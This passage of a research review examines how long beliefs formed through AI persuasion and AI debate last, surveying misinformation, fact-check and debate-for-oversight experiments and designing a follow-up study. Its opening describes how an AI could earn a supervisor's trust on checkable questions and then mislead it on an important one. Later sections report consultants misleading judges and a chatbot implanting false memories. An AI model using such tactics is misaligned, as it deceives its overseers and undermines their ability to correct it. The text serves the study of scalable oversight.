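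Feedback therefore led people to trust the adviser according to its past accuracy, which is different from making them better at recognising the truth. In the first experiment, an AI that had been right four times in a row argued for a false answer with 24 people and persuaded 23 of them. An AI trying to mislead a supervisor on one important question could first earn trust on questions the supervisor could check.

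The quiz results are slightly more hopeful. Over the ten questions, people became less willing to follow Claude and DeepSeek when they argued for wrong answers, by about 1.6 and 1.3 percentage points per question respectively. Their willingness to follow arguments for right answers didn't fall significantly. Liu and colleagues also found that people who had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude less often afterwards, 60.5% of the time compared with 72.6% before. This may be partly because participants had money at stake and knew from the start that their partner's input might not be helpful. But to learn this way, people need some questions where they know the answer well enough to notice that the AI is wrong, and scalable oversight is meant for questions where the judge usually doesn't.

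## Do beliefs in true and false conclusions fade at different rates?

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether beliefs in true and false conclusions fade at different rates. A direct test would randomly assign people to hear an AI system argue for either a true or a false conclusion, then compare how much of the belief change remained in each group weeks later.

Researchers have compared arguments for true and false conclusions, and have measured beliefs weeks later, but in separate studies. Liu and colleagues and Jones and colleagues randomly varied whether a persuader argued for the right answer, and *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* compared honest and deceptive explanations of headlines, but all three studies measured beliefs only on the same day. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), which varied how detailed and confident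 an AI's answers were, had no follow-up either. In studies that did follow up weeks later on questions of fact, the AI had nearly always argued for the truth. It corrected myths in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, and in *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (2026), researchers followed up two and three weeks after people watched AI videos correcting false health claims.

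In the first version of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that truth has an advantage in producing lasting change. They base this on their finding that very large shifts in belief were about twice as common towards the truth as away from it. But they measured those shifts only minutes after the conversation, and say the idea needs more research.

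### Correcting falsehoods on the same day

One reason for the gap is that researchers don't like to leave people believing something false. In the conspiracy experiments, a second AI system corrected participants' new beliefs within the session, so a follow-up could not have measured how long uncorrected false beliefs last.

Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, faced the same problem. In May 2020 they showed readers of an Irish news website four true stories about COVID-19 and two they had made up, including one about a drug company rushing out a vaccine despite a high rate of complications. Straight afterwards they told the readers which stories were false. When 1,547 of them returned a week later, their average rating of how true the false stories were had fallen from 28.9 to 20.6 out of 100.

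To find out how much of that fall came from the correction, the researchers would have needed a group that never received it. They were very reluctant to leave people uncorrected during a pandemic, so they held back two of their four false stories until the follow-up. People rated these new stories at 22.1 and the corrected ones at 18.9, so most of the fall seems to have come from people becoming more suspicious of such stories in general. The study is reassuring about debriefing, but it can't show how long people would have kept believing the false stories without a correction.

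Ethics is probably only part of the explanation. Greene and Murphy cite a review that found fewer than a quarter of recent misinformation papers reported correcting the specific falsehoods participants had seen. Follow-ups also take time and money, and some participants don't return. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* shows that long follow-ups are feasible, and its participants returned at similar rates whether they had faced AI or human persuaders.

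### Why true conclusions might last longer

Someone who looks into a subject later, or comes across it in the news, will mostly find support for true conclusions and not for false ones. This will have little effect on beliefs about subjects that rarely come up, such as why Pashkov sold the arms.

People can also rebuild the reasons for a true conclusion after forgetting them. Months after an AI persuades someone that the sourdough starter reaches half its final size on day nine, that person may have forgotten the conversation but can work out the answer again by thinking about the last day. Someone the AI persuaded that the answer is day five has no sound argument to rebuild. *Just the Facts* found that evidence and reasoning accounted for most of the drop in conspiracy beliefs, so people who remember some of that evidence may be able to reconstruct the argument.

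But people can rebuild mistakes too. Day five is a tempting answer even if nobody argues for it, because it's half of ten. Someone who has forgotten the argument for day nine may make the same mistake again, and someone who was talked into day five may still feel that it's right. A belief might therefore last longer if people would reach it on their own. When Jones and colleagues tested their questions on 90 students, the average score was 47%, so people left to themselves often reach the wrong answer on questions like these.

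The large shifts that Costello and colleagues observed could also make beliefs in true conclusions last longer. Someone whose belief in a conspiracy theory falls from 55 to 10 may have given it up altogether, whereas someone who moves from 55 to 68 still has doubts and may drift back. But regression to the mean would probably undo part of the largest shifts. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to find out which effect is bigger.

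### Why false conclusions might last as long, or longer

People often keep using information after learning that it's false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. According to *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information* (Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky, 2017), simply telling people that something is untrue typically only halves how often they refer to it afterwards. People can therefore keep believing a false conclusion after learning that the evidence for it was wrong.

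*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) explains that to remove this influence, people need another explanation to replace the false one. If someone told the judge only that Pashkov wasn't trying to make trouble for the Americans, the judge still wouldn't know why Pashkov sold the arms and might return to the old answer. The truthful debater did better by saying that Pashkov wanted scapegoats.

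Repetition also makes statements more believable. Swire and colleagues cite an experiment in which people heard rumours about campus life up to nine times, and their belief rose with each repetition, though by less each time. An AI system will repeat its conclusion throughout a conversation whether that conclusion is true or false, so repetition alone gives neither side an advantage. But it is a problem for corrections, which usually have to repeat the false claim to deny it.

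To reject a familiar claim, people have to remember that someone corrected it. Recalling a correction takes effort and gets harder with time, while the sense of having heard the claim before comes automatically and hardly fades. A year later, a person might recognise the claim that Mozart makes babies cleverer without remembering that it was false. *Recalling fake news during real news corrections can impair or enhance memory* notes that belief in myths returns more after longer delays and among older adults, the same cases in which people remember corrections less well.

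Familiarity may help an old belief recover after a correction, but it doesn't seem to create much belief by itself. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* reports three experiments on whether correcting a falsehood that people have never heard makes them more likely to believe it. The first found weak signs that it does, but the two later ones found substantial evidence that it doesn't, even when people were distracted while reading and answered a week later. People can also remember a false story without believing it. At the end of Greene and Murphy's follow-up, between 18% and 25% of participants said this about each false story.

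### Affirmed facts and rejected myths

Swire and colleagues ran a study that resembles the missing comparison, but without AI. They asked 93 students to rate their belief in 20 facts and 20 myths from 0 to 10. The initial ratings were similar, averaging 5.7 for the facts and 6.0 for the myths. After rating each statement, the students read that it was true or false, sometimes with three or four sentences explaining why. Different groups of students then rated the statements again immediately, after 30 minutes or after a week.

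Belief in the facts rose and stayed up for the week, while belief in the myths fell but had partly recovered a week later. The difference was clear (p < 0.001), although there were only about 30 students at each delay. A second experiment with 109 people aged 50 or over found the same pattern in the first week. It also tested people after three weeks, and found that between the first week and the third they forgot what they had learned about facts and myths at about the same rate.

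The experiment compares accepting a true statement with rejecting a false one. Both halves tried to move people towards the truth, so the results don't show that true beliefs last longer than false ones. Someone who rejects the claim that playing Mozart to a baby raises its IQ, for example, also ends up with a true belief. After an affirmation, a feeling of familiarity and a memory of the explanation both suggest that the statement is true. After a rejection, the familiarity still suggests that the statement is true, but the explanation suggests that it is false.

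An older experiment by Skurnik and colleagues, which Swire and colleagues describe, separates this effect from the truth of the claims. All its health claims were true, but the experimenters labelled some of them false. Three days later, older adults were especially likely to remember a claim as true if they had repeatedly read that it was false. In this case, the drift towards accepting familiar statements brought people back to the truth. The experiment had no control group, and some participants may have distrusted labels that contradicted what they knew, so the evidence is only suggestive.

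The facts and myths in the later study also differed in other ways. In a pilot test, people rated the candidate myths as more familiar than the facts (4.5 versus 3.4 out of 5), so corrections of the myths had to compete with older memories. Ratings of the facts also ended closer to the top of the scale than ratings of the myths did to the bottom. Someone who went from completely to fairly certain of a fact might still choose 10, which would hide some of the fading.

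Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Fact-Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, found an even larger difference between affirming true claims and rejecting false ones. People in the United States, France and South Africa rated posts about the 2024 Paris Olympics from 1 (very accurate) to 6 (very inaccurate), then learned which were true. About three weeks later, they rated the true posts they had seen before at 2.2 and new true posts at 3.4. They rated the false posts they had seen at 3.86 and new false posts at 3.79, a difference that was not significant. The confirmations seem to have had a lasting effect and the corrections almost none.

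However, nobody rated the posts straight after the fact-checks, so the corrections may have faded or may never have had much effect. The true posts seem to have been the same for everyone, and people already found the ones they saw first slightly more believable, at 3.1. From that starting point, the improvement was 0.9 points instead of 1.2. The Games also took place between the two surveys, and news coverage could have confirmed some of the true posts. Two of the six corrections lasted, and the effect was clearest for a false claim about a vaccine requirement.

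Other studies of fact-checks report different durations for their effects. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Extend the power of a fact-check with accuracy prompts* summarises two experiments with nearly 7,000 US adults, in which the effects weakened after about five to seven days. People reminded to consider whether the claims were accurate were more likely to retain the correction for up to two weeks. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) cites experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom in which fact-checks still had a detectable effect after two weeks. These results may be compatible, because an effect can weaken within a week and still be detectable after two. But both concern how long people remember the truth after reading it, and neither includes people who received a convincing argument for something false.

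These studies suggest that, if familiarity matters, an AI system that argues for a false statement should have a more lasting effect than one that argues against a false statement. Yet in the original conspiracy study, the AI argued against false statements and the effect didn't detectably fade in two months. One possible reason is that the AI gave far more detail than a typical fact-check. In both experiments by Swire and colleagues, detailed explanations had a more lasting effect than bare labels, although among people over 65, the extra detail didn't affect how well they rejected myths.

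In a debate, the effect of familiarity would depend on the question. When each debater proposes an answer, as in the debate about Pashkov, the judge hears both answers repeatedly, so familiarity should favour neither. When the question is whether a single claim is true, familiarity should favour the debater who says yes, whether or not that debater is right.

### A week with an uncorrected falsehood

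Only a few AI studies have left people with a false belief for a week. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery, then randomly divided them into four groups. In one group, a chatbot playing a police interviewer asked 25 questions, five of which contained false details. For example, it asked about a security camera where the robbers had parked their car, though they had arrived on foot. When people agreed with a false detail, the chatbot praised them and elaborated on it. The control group had no interview.

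The chatbot group's average number of false memories, out of a possible five, was 1.82 immediately afterwards and 1.84 a week later. Chan and colleagues conclude that the false memories remained constant. But the control group's average rose from 0.54 to 1.02, perhaps because people had forgotten parts of the video and were guessing. The difference between the groups therefore shrank from 1.28 to 0.82, so 64% of the chatbot's effect remained after a week.

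With about 50 people in each group, the 0.82 has a margin of error of nearly 0.5 either way, so retention could be anywhere from about 28% to 100%. The difference between the 64% and the 80% that remained ten days after the psychology corrections doesn't show that true beliefs last longer, because a false detail in the memory of a video is very different from a belief about how the brain works. The chatbot also slipped the false details into its questions and agreed with people who accepted them, rather than arguing for anything.

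The study also measured confidence in true memories, but these measurements can't show whether true beliefs from a chatbot last as long as false ones. People had formed the true memories by watching the video, and the chatbot had no detectable effect on their confidence in them. A fair comparison would have required the chatbot to suggest some true details that people had missed, so that the researchers could check whether memories of those details lasted as long as the false memories.

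In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people 12 tasks in which an AI's answer either was neutral or used manipulative tactics, such as appealing to experts or creating a sense of urgency. They measured the effects immediately, after 24 hours and after a week. On an index of persistence from 0 to 1, answers that appealed to experts scored 0.61 after a week, compared with 0.32 for neutral answers.

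This index is hard to interpret as a measure of retention. It comes from a mathematical model, similar to those used for epidemics, in which people move between being susceptible, influenced and recovered. Neutral answers also score well above zero, although they contain no manipulation whose effect could persist. The four manipulative tactics rank in the same order on the index as on immediate effect, so a high score could simply mean that the tactic worked better to begin with. The study suggests that an appeal to authority still has some influence a week later. It doesn't show whether beliefs in true and false conclusions fade at different rates, because the manipulative and neutral answers had much the same content.

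### Designing the missing experiment

Researchers could run a direct test using methods that already exist.

1. Participants see about 30 questions, each with two possible answers, and rate from 0 to 100 how likely the true answer is, without knowing which one it is.
2. Each person discusses the question they were least sure about with an AI system, which argues for the true answer or the false one at random.
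3. Participants rate all the questions again immediately and a month later.
4. After the last rating, the researchers send everyone the right answers, including people who dropped out.

The questions that Jones and colleagues used would be a good start. They have known answers, and in the trial with 90 students, between 38% and 58% of answers were correct on half the questions. Hardly anyone would be harmed by holding a false belief about a topic like sourdough for a month, which makes it easier to justify leaving false beliefs uncorrected until the follow-up. Jones and colleagues told participants beforehand that the study involved some deception and that they would learn the details at the end, and the same warning would work here. The warning might make people more suspicious, but in *Just the Facts*, warning participants that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference.

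The researchers could also give a random subgroup the right answers on the first day. Comparing this subgroup with the other participants a month later would show how much same-day corrections alter the results of ordinary studies, and whether the false arguments still influence people who know they were false.

#### Separating truth from prior belief

People may drift back to what they believed before, and this could be mistaken for an effect of truth. Someone talked out of the right answer would drift back towards it, just as someone talked out of a wrong answer would. Prior belief also affects how far people move in the first place. In *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, fact-checks had the least effect on the third of participants who were most sceptical about vaccines, and misinformation had no detectable effect on them.

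The main comparison should use questions that people are unsure about. Their beliefs start near 50, so they have about as much room to rise as to fall, and people have no strong belief to return to. The model that Jones and colleagues fitted also predicts that unsure people are almost equally easy to persuade of true and false answers. The immediate effects would then be similar, which would make the later ones easier to compare.

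Each person could then discuss two more questions with the AI, one they had confidently got right and one they had confidently got wrong. The AI would again argue for the true or false answer at random. Researchers could then test whether people return to their old beliefs faster when those beliefs are true. This comparison would be harder to interpret, because researchers can't randomly assign what people already know, and people who already agree with the AI can't move much further toward its answer.

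#### Control ratings

Ratings can drift even without persuasion, as the control groups in the misconception and false-memory studies did. Let T be the average belief in the true answer a month after hearing the case for it, F the average after hearing the case for the false answer, and C the average among people who discussed neither. The case for the true answer has an effect of T − C, and the case for the false answer has an effect of C − F. The difference between them is

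(T − C) − (C − F) = T + F − 2C.

An error of one point in C therefore changes the result by two points. For example, if only people in the control group looked up the answers, C would rise, and the effect of the case for the truth would seem to have faded more than it did.

The researchers can measure C precisely without recruiting a large control group. Each person discusses only a few of the 30 questions, so the control ratings for a question can come from people who were equally unsure about it but didn't discuss it. To check whether discussing some questions changes people's answers to the others, the researchers can have a smaller group talk with the AI about something unrelated.

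#### Finding out why

If beliefs in true conclusions did last longer, it might be because people looked up the answers. To test this, researchers could include questions about a short story written for the experiment and let participants read only part of it. Participants couldn't look up the answers, and no later news could confirm them. If true beliefs lasted longer only on the other questions, that would suggest later evidence was the cause. If they lasted longer on the story questions too, the cause would have to be the arguments or how people remember them.

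The follow-up should also ask people whether they looked anything up. To find out what they remember, the researchers could adapt methods from studies described in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*. Those studies separately test whether people remember the true information, whether they remember that someone corrected a false headline, and what they believe.

#### How many people it would take

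In the earlier invented example, 4.8 of the original 12 points remained for the true conclusion after a month and 3.0 for the false one, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of returning people needed in each of the two groups is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / (4.8 − 3.0)² ≈ 1,940.

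This assumes that the control ratings are precise enough to ignore their error. With 500 people in each group, the chance of detecting the difference would be only about 30%. Adjusting for first ratings, which often lets researchers use fewer people, would help little here because everyone starts near the middle of the scale.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, the immediate effect was nearly 37 points, and at the two-month follow-up, ratings in the group the AI had corrected had a standard deviation of about 30 points.

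| Immediate shift | Standard deviation | Points left at one month (true and false) | Returning people needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 20 points | 4.8 and 3.0 | 1,940 |
| 12 points | 30 points | 4.8 and 3.0 | 4,360 |
| 36 points | 30 points | 14.4 and 9.0 | 480 |

Retention is 40% for true conclusions and 25% for false ones in every row. The best way to make the experiment affordable is therefore to choose questions on which a good argument changes people's beliefs a lot. This is another reason to use questions with right answers, since most of the unsure students in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues switched to the AI's answer.

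The researchers would also need to recruit extra people because some would not return. If 69% came back, as in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, they would need to start with about 2,800 people per group to end up with 1,940. Even then, they could estimate the difference in retention only to within about 10 percentage points either way. If they found no difference, a gap as large as 40% versus 25% would be unlikely, but beliefs in true conclusions could still fade slightly faster or slower than beliefs in false ones.

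## What have experiments with AI debates shown about judges' beliefs?

Judges are usually more accurate after hearing two AI systems argue than after hearing one, mostly because they are less likely to abandon a right answer. Researchers measured these beliefs at the end of a session and do not appear to have asked judges again days or weeks later, so nobody knows how much of a belief formed by debate lasts.

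### Stories the judge has not read

Experiments before 2025 mostly used questions about stories. Parrish and colleagues (2022) let judges skim a story for a limited time, then gave them short arguments for two possible answers. The judges did no better with the arguments than without them. Michael and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judges and let the debates run longer, and judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The researchers thought that more careful judges would have avoided many of the errors in debates, but not those in consultancies. Two of the researchers judged 36 debates between people and got every one right, though they knew the method well and wanted it to work.

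In 2024, Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with AI systems. Human judges were right 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% for judges who answered without the story or any arguments. Human judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debates than after consultancies.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) used only AI judges and added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic, as well as questions with images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to defend. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped reliably only when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* takes results like these as a sign that some of debate's benefit comes from debaters finding evidence for the judge, not from the judge checking arguments better.

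### Judges who come with opinions

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the experiment closest to persuasion research, used judges who already had opinions about the topic, unlike judges who are asked about Pashkov without having read "The Cool War". From 650 people on Prolific, a website that recruits participants for paid studies, the researchers chose 34 whose views on COVID-19 matched the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics. These 68 people judged whether claims about the disease were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

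In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds, one that the claim was true and the other that it was false, and the judge could question either. In each consultancy, a single copy argued for an assigned answer. Every copy had reference sources to cite. Judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating from 0 to 100 before and after each session. Sessions took about 11 minutes, and there were 448 of each kind.

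| Judges and format | Right before | Right after | Changed their verdict | Moved towards the truth | Average shift in truth-aligned confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 24.1% | 58.6% | +15.3 |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 56.0% | 38.3% | 47.1% | −12.6 |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 28.2% | 60.2% | +14.6 |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 34.8% | 50.2% | +6.9 |

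Truth-aligned confidence weights a judge's confidence by whether the verdict is right, so it rises when judges become surer of a right verdict or less sure of a wrong one.

Overall, judges were right 70.1% of the time after debates and 60.0% after consultancies. The difference was 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. The sceptics' difference was not statistically significant, and more than half of it existed before the sessions began. The final version of the paper adds claims about climate change and reports an advantage for debate of 4 to 10 points across the two topics. The advantage on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the advantage on climate was presumably smaller.

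Mainstream judges abandoned 13% of their right answers in debates and 36% in consultancies. They gave up wrong answers at nearly the same rate in both, about 43% in debates and 42% in consultancies. An opposing debater seems to have protected judges from bad arguments without making good ones more persuasive.

Much the same was true of judges who began unsure, with an initial confidence of 40 or less. In debates, 12% of their right answers became wrong, compared with 41% in consultancies. Judges who were confidently wrong may have done better with a single adviser, correcting 42% of their answers in consultancies and 33% in debates, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

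In the consultancies, judges' accuracy depended heavily on which answer the consultant had to defend. The share of judges who were right rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant argued for the truth, and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the false answer. In percentage points, arguments for the false answer lowered accuracy about as much as arguments for the truth raised it, which is close to what Liu and colleagues found in their quiz.

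Some judges changed their answers for reasons other than persuasion. About 10% of those who started with the right answer abandoned it even though the consultant agreed with them, and 19% of those who started with the wrong answer abandoned it while the consultant was defending it. Some were probably guessing, or noticed something in the sources. A follow-up would record some changes like these, and researchers could mistake them for the effect of persuasion fading.

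Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after also became more confident, by 20 points in consultancies and 10 in debates. The researchers summarised calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. Debate judges scored 0.231 and consultancy judges 0.335. Always saying 50%, which gives no information, would score 0.25, so consultancy judges did worse than that and debate judges only slightly better.

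The study is a weaker test of strong prior beliefs than it looks. Mainstream and sceptical judges were almost equally accurate at the start, so a judge's general view of the pandemic did little to predict whether they would be right about a particular claim. For example, someone can firmly believe in masks without knowing how cloth masks compare with surgical ones. It remains unclear how debate would affect beliefs that judges care about, such as the conspiracy theories that Costello and colleagues studied.

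### When the judge knows which answer the model prefers

A consultant who is wrong half the time is useful for experiments, but in practice a judge will often know what the model answered and expect it to be right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested this situation with 192 people and questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. The researchers told participants that the model was right most of the time, but not always. Half of the participants read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers before talking freely with it.

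Reading both cases made people more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. Any overall gain may have been too small to detect. GPT-4 was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so a gain of 8 points on those would add just 2 points to the total. The opposing case may also have led some people to abandon right answers. If so, debate would help most with unreliable models and could do some harm with reliable ones.

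In a second study, participants checked GPT-4's answers by searching the web, some with guidance from GPT-4 on how to search. With or without this guidance, they became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. This casts some doubt on the idea that true beliefs should last longer because people can look things up. A person who searches with an answer already in mind may find support for it even if it is wrong. However, the participants searched right after reading a detailed answer, and someone who comes across the subject a month later may be more open to contrary evidence.

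The same paper reanalysed an earlier experiment with more encouraging results, in which people working with a language model outperformed both people and models working separately. On questions of factual knowledge, participants were less likely to be right if they kept talking to the model after the first exchange. The researchers suspect that many participants succeeded by following a simple rule of answering when they knew and otherwise accepting the model's answer. That rule stops working when the model has more knowledge than the judge on every subject.

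### Does the judge need an argument, or only a second opinion?

Participants in *Confirmation bias* read two separate cases, neither of which answered the other, so the experiment didn't test whether the back-and-forth of a debate adds anything. The best evidence on that comes from AI judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model proposed a solution to a problem, a second copy of it criticised or endorsed the solution, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic couldn't quote any text that was hidden from the judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) extended the experiment to mathematics.

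Their measure, macro-F1, averages the judge's performance on correct solutions and on incorrect ones. A judge that accepted every solution from Claude Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

| Task | Proposer and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
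| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
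| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight pairings as successes for debate because they compare it with consultancy, a one-sided defence of the solution. In one of the five, gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge did just as well with no arguments, so debate only avoided the damage that consultancy would have done. In the other four, debate also beat showing the judge the solution without arguments, mostly because judges rejected more wrong solutions.

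In every successful pairing, a single critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and rebuttals added almost nothing. If human judges are similar, they gain mainly from learning that there is a case against an answer and what it is, which fits the result in *Confirmation bias*. But human judges may differ. The judge in the debate about Pashkov got the answer right because the truthful debater offered another quotation after the first one failed.

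The gains depended on the critic being better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the original paper, the researchers also found that judges had to check the critic's claims. Where debate failed, judges tended to summarise the critic's objection as though it were testimony. The researchers later suggested that even the successful judges may largely have been accepting a better-informed critic's view without checking it. With the larger Qwen models on code, one measure of the judge's accuracy was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong.

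Julian Michael, who led the experiment with the science-fiction stories, objected that this was more a grading aid than a debate, because the critic was free to agree and nobody had to argue for a falsehood. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their format isn't adversarial. They chose it partly because an adviser forced to defend a false answer is a weak baseline for debate. The objection matters for oversight because the original proposal relies on a judge coping with a debater who is trying to mislead. In an earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako, both debaters proposed solutions, and debate significantly lowered the accuracy of verdicts in six of eight comparisons.

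Results from AI judges may not apply to people. In a 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, humans corrected their judgments through debate, but weaker AI models did not.

### Arguing against one's own belief

Experiments that use questions with right answers treat a debater defending a false answer as lying, even though it might sincerely believe that answer and defend it as well as any other debater would. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tried to separate sincerity from truth by using moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer. They asked four models each question repeatedly and in different words, and kept the 145 questions that each model answered consistently. The models then debated one another before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

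Models won more often when they defended the position they had stated as their own. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's stated position as better, especially for clarity and relevance. One possible explanation is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may tend to share the debaters' moral views and so favour the sincere side even when its arguments are no better. The higher win rate is therefore only modest evidence that lying is harder than telling the truth.

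Carro and colleagues also found that when debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second. Speaking second doesn't make a debater more likely to be right, so if human judges have the same bias, their verdicts may depend partly on which argument they heard last.

### Why one-sided retention figures may not carry over

Unlike most participants in persuasion studies, a debate judge hears the opposing case before deciding, and there is reason to expect the resulting belief to last longer. In 1953, Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis played students a radio programme about how soon the Soviet Union could produce atomic bombs in large numbers. One version gave only the arguments for its conclusion, while another also dealt with arguments against it. A week later, some students heard a programme arguing the opposite. Among these students, the original programme's effect almost disappeared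 in those who had heard the one-sided version, but most of it remained in those who had heard both sides. Among students who never heard the opposing programme, the effects of the two versions lasted about equally well.

If that holds for AI debates, a judge's belief should resist later counterarguments better than the roughly 40% retention for political attitudes suggests. Hearing both sides might make no difference if nobody brings the subject up again. The radio programme also differed from a debate in that a single speaker chose which objections to mention, whereas a debater picks the objections most likely to win.

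Judges may also think harder than participants in a persuasion study. They know that one side is wrong, and in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* they had to write down a reason for their verdict. The AI systems in that study cited conflicting evidence in about two-thirds of debates and roughly half of consultancies. The elaboration model predicts that beliefs formed through careful thought will last.

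On the other hand, a debate gives the judge arguments for each answer. Someone who later forgets the details may remember only that the question was disputed, and their confidence may drift back towards 50%. Skeptical Science, a website about climate research, describes a related problem in journalism, where giving contrarians as much space as mainstream scientists lowers people's estimates of how much scientists agree. Debate gives both sides equal space by design and relies on the judge to notice which arguments failed. A follow-up would have to test whether the judge still remembers which ones failed.

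Retention is also harder to interpret when people move in both directions. In the debates with mainstream judges, 15.5% of verdicts went from wrong to right and 8.6% from right to wrong, a net gain of 6.9 points. If half of each group later went back to their first answers, the gain would halve to about 3.5 points. But if half of the corrected judges went back and none of the misled ones did, judges would end up about 1 point less accurate than before the debate. We can't tell these outcomes apart using a retention figure from one-sided conversations, because it covers movement in only one direction.

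Verdicts and beliefs seem to move together at first. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), Llama 3.1 405B took part in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters, with five raters for each debate. Raters' own views tended to shift towards the side they had picked as the winner, whether that was the AI or the human. The debate may have persuaded them, or they may have adjusted their views to match their verdict, in which case the shift could disappear as soon as they no longer had a verdict to defend.

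### Which judges could researchers ask again?

Several of these experiments already have the first two measurements that a retention study needs.

| Study | Who judged | What the researchers measured | Use for a follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Probability of each answer after every round | Detailed, but the debates took place by 2023 |
| Khan and colleagues | People and AI models | Verdict and confidence | Large, but the debates took place by early 2024 |
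| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 68 people, and AI models | Verdict and confidence before and after | Best for comparing true and false conclusions |
| *Confirmation bias*, first study | 192 people | Probability of each answer before and after | Best for comparing one side with two |
| *This House Debates AI* | Five raters per debate | Stance before and after | Attitudes only, with no right answers |
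| Kenton, Carro (2025), Elasky and their colleagues | AI models | Verdict | None |

AI judges can't show how long belief changes last, because a model that starts a new conversation retains nothing from the debate unless someone gives it the transcript. Researchers also can't easily substitute AI models for human judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* had GPT-4o imitate its human judges using their demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs. The simulated judges were more accurate than the people (78.5% compared with 70.1%), but after debates the two agreed only 66% of the time. Two judges with those accuracies would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated.

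The COVID-19 consultancies nearly provide the missing test of whether true and false beliefs fade at different rates. The consultant argued for the truth in 218 sessions and for the false answer in 230, and the immediate effects were similar, at 22 and 24 points. To complete the test, researchers could ask the judges about those claims again, using claims the judges had never discussed as a comparison. The data and code are public, but finding the judges would require the original team's recruitment records.

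The samples would be small, however. If half of the judges came back, each set would have about 110 sessions, and the share of right answers in each would have a margin of error of at least 9 points. If 40% of the effect remained for true conclusions and 25% for false ones, the difference would be only about 3 points, which is smaller than that margin. The debates provide even less data, since among mainstream judges they changed about 36 verdicts from wrong to right and about 20 from right to wrong. More than a year has also passed, and the judges may have read about the same claims elsewhere in that time.

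The first study in *Confirmation bias* randomly assigned people to read both cases or neither before talking to GPT-4, so a follow-up could show whether hearing the other side first makes later beliefs more stable. Each group started with fewer than 100 people, so the follow-up would detect only a large difference. Researchers planning a new debate experiment could avoid most of these problems by telling judges at the start to expect another survey a month later.

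## When does oversight by debate depend on lasting belief?

Nobody has measured how long a judge's belief lasts after a debate, but for some purposes it makes no difference. It depends on what people do with the verdict, which has four main uses:

1. A training label: the developer records the verdict at once and rewards or penalises the AI system accordingly.
2. A standing decision: people act on the verdict and have to go on agreeing with it for months, for instance by keeping a restriction on an AI system in place.
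3. The judge's next case: the judge hears more debates, and may judge them differently because of the last one.
4. A second verdict: someone puts the question to the judge again later, to check the first answer.

Fading has no effect on a training label. It can affect the other three, and sometimes it improves them.

### Labels recorded at once

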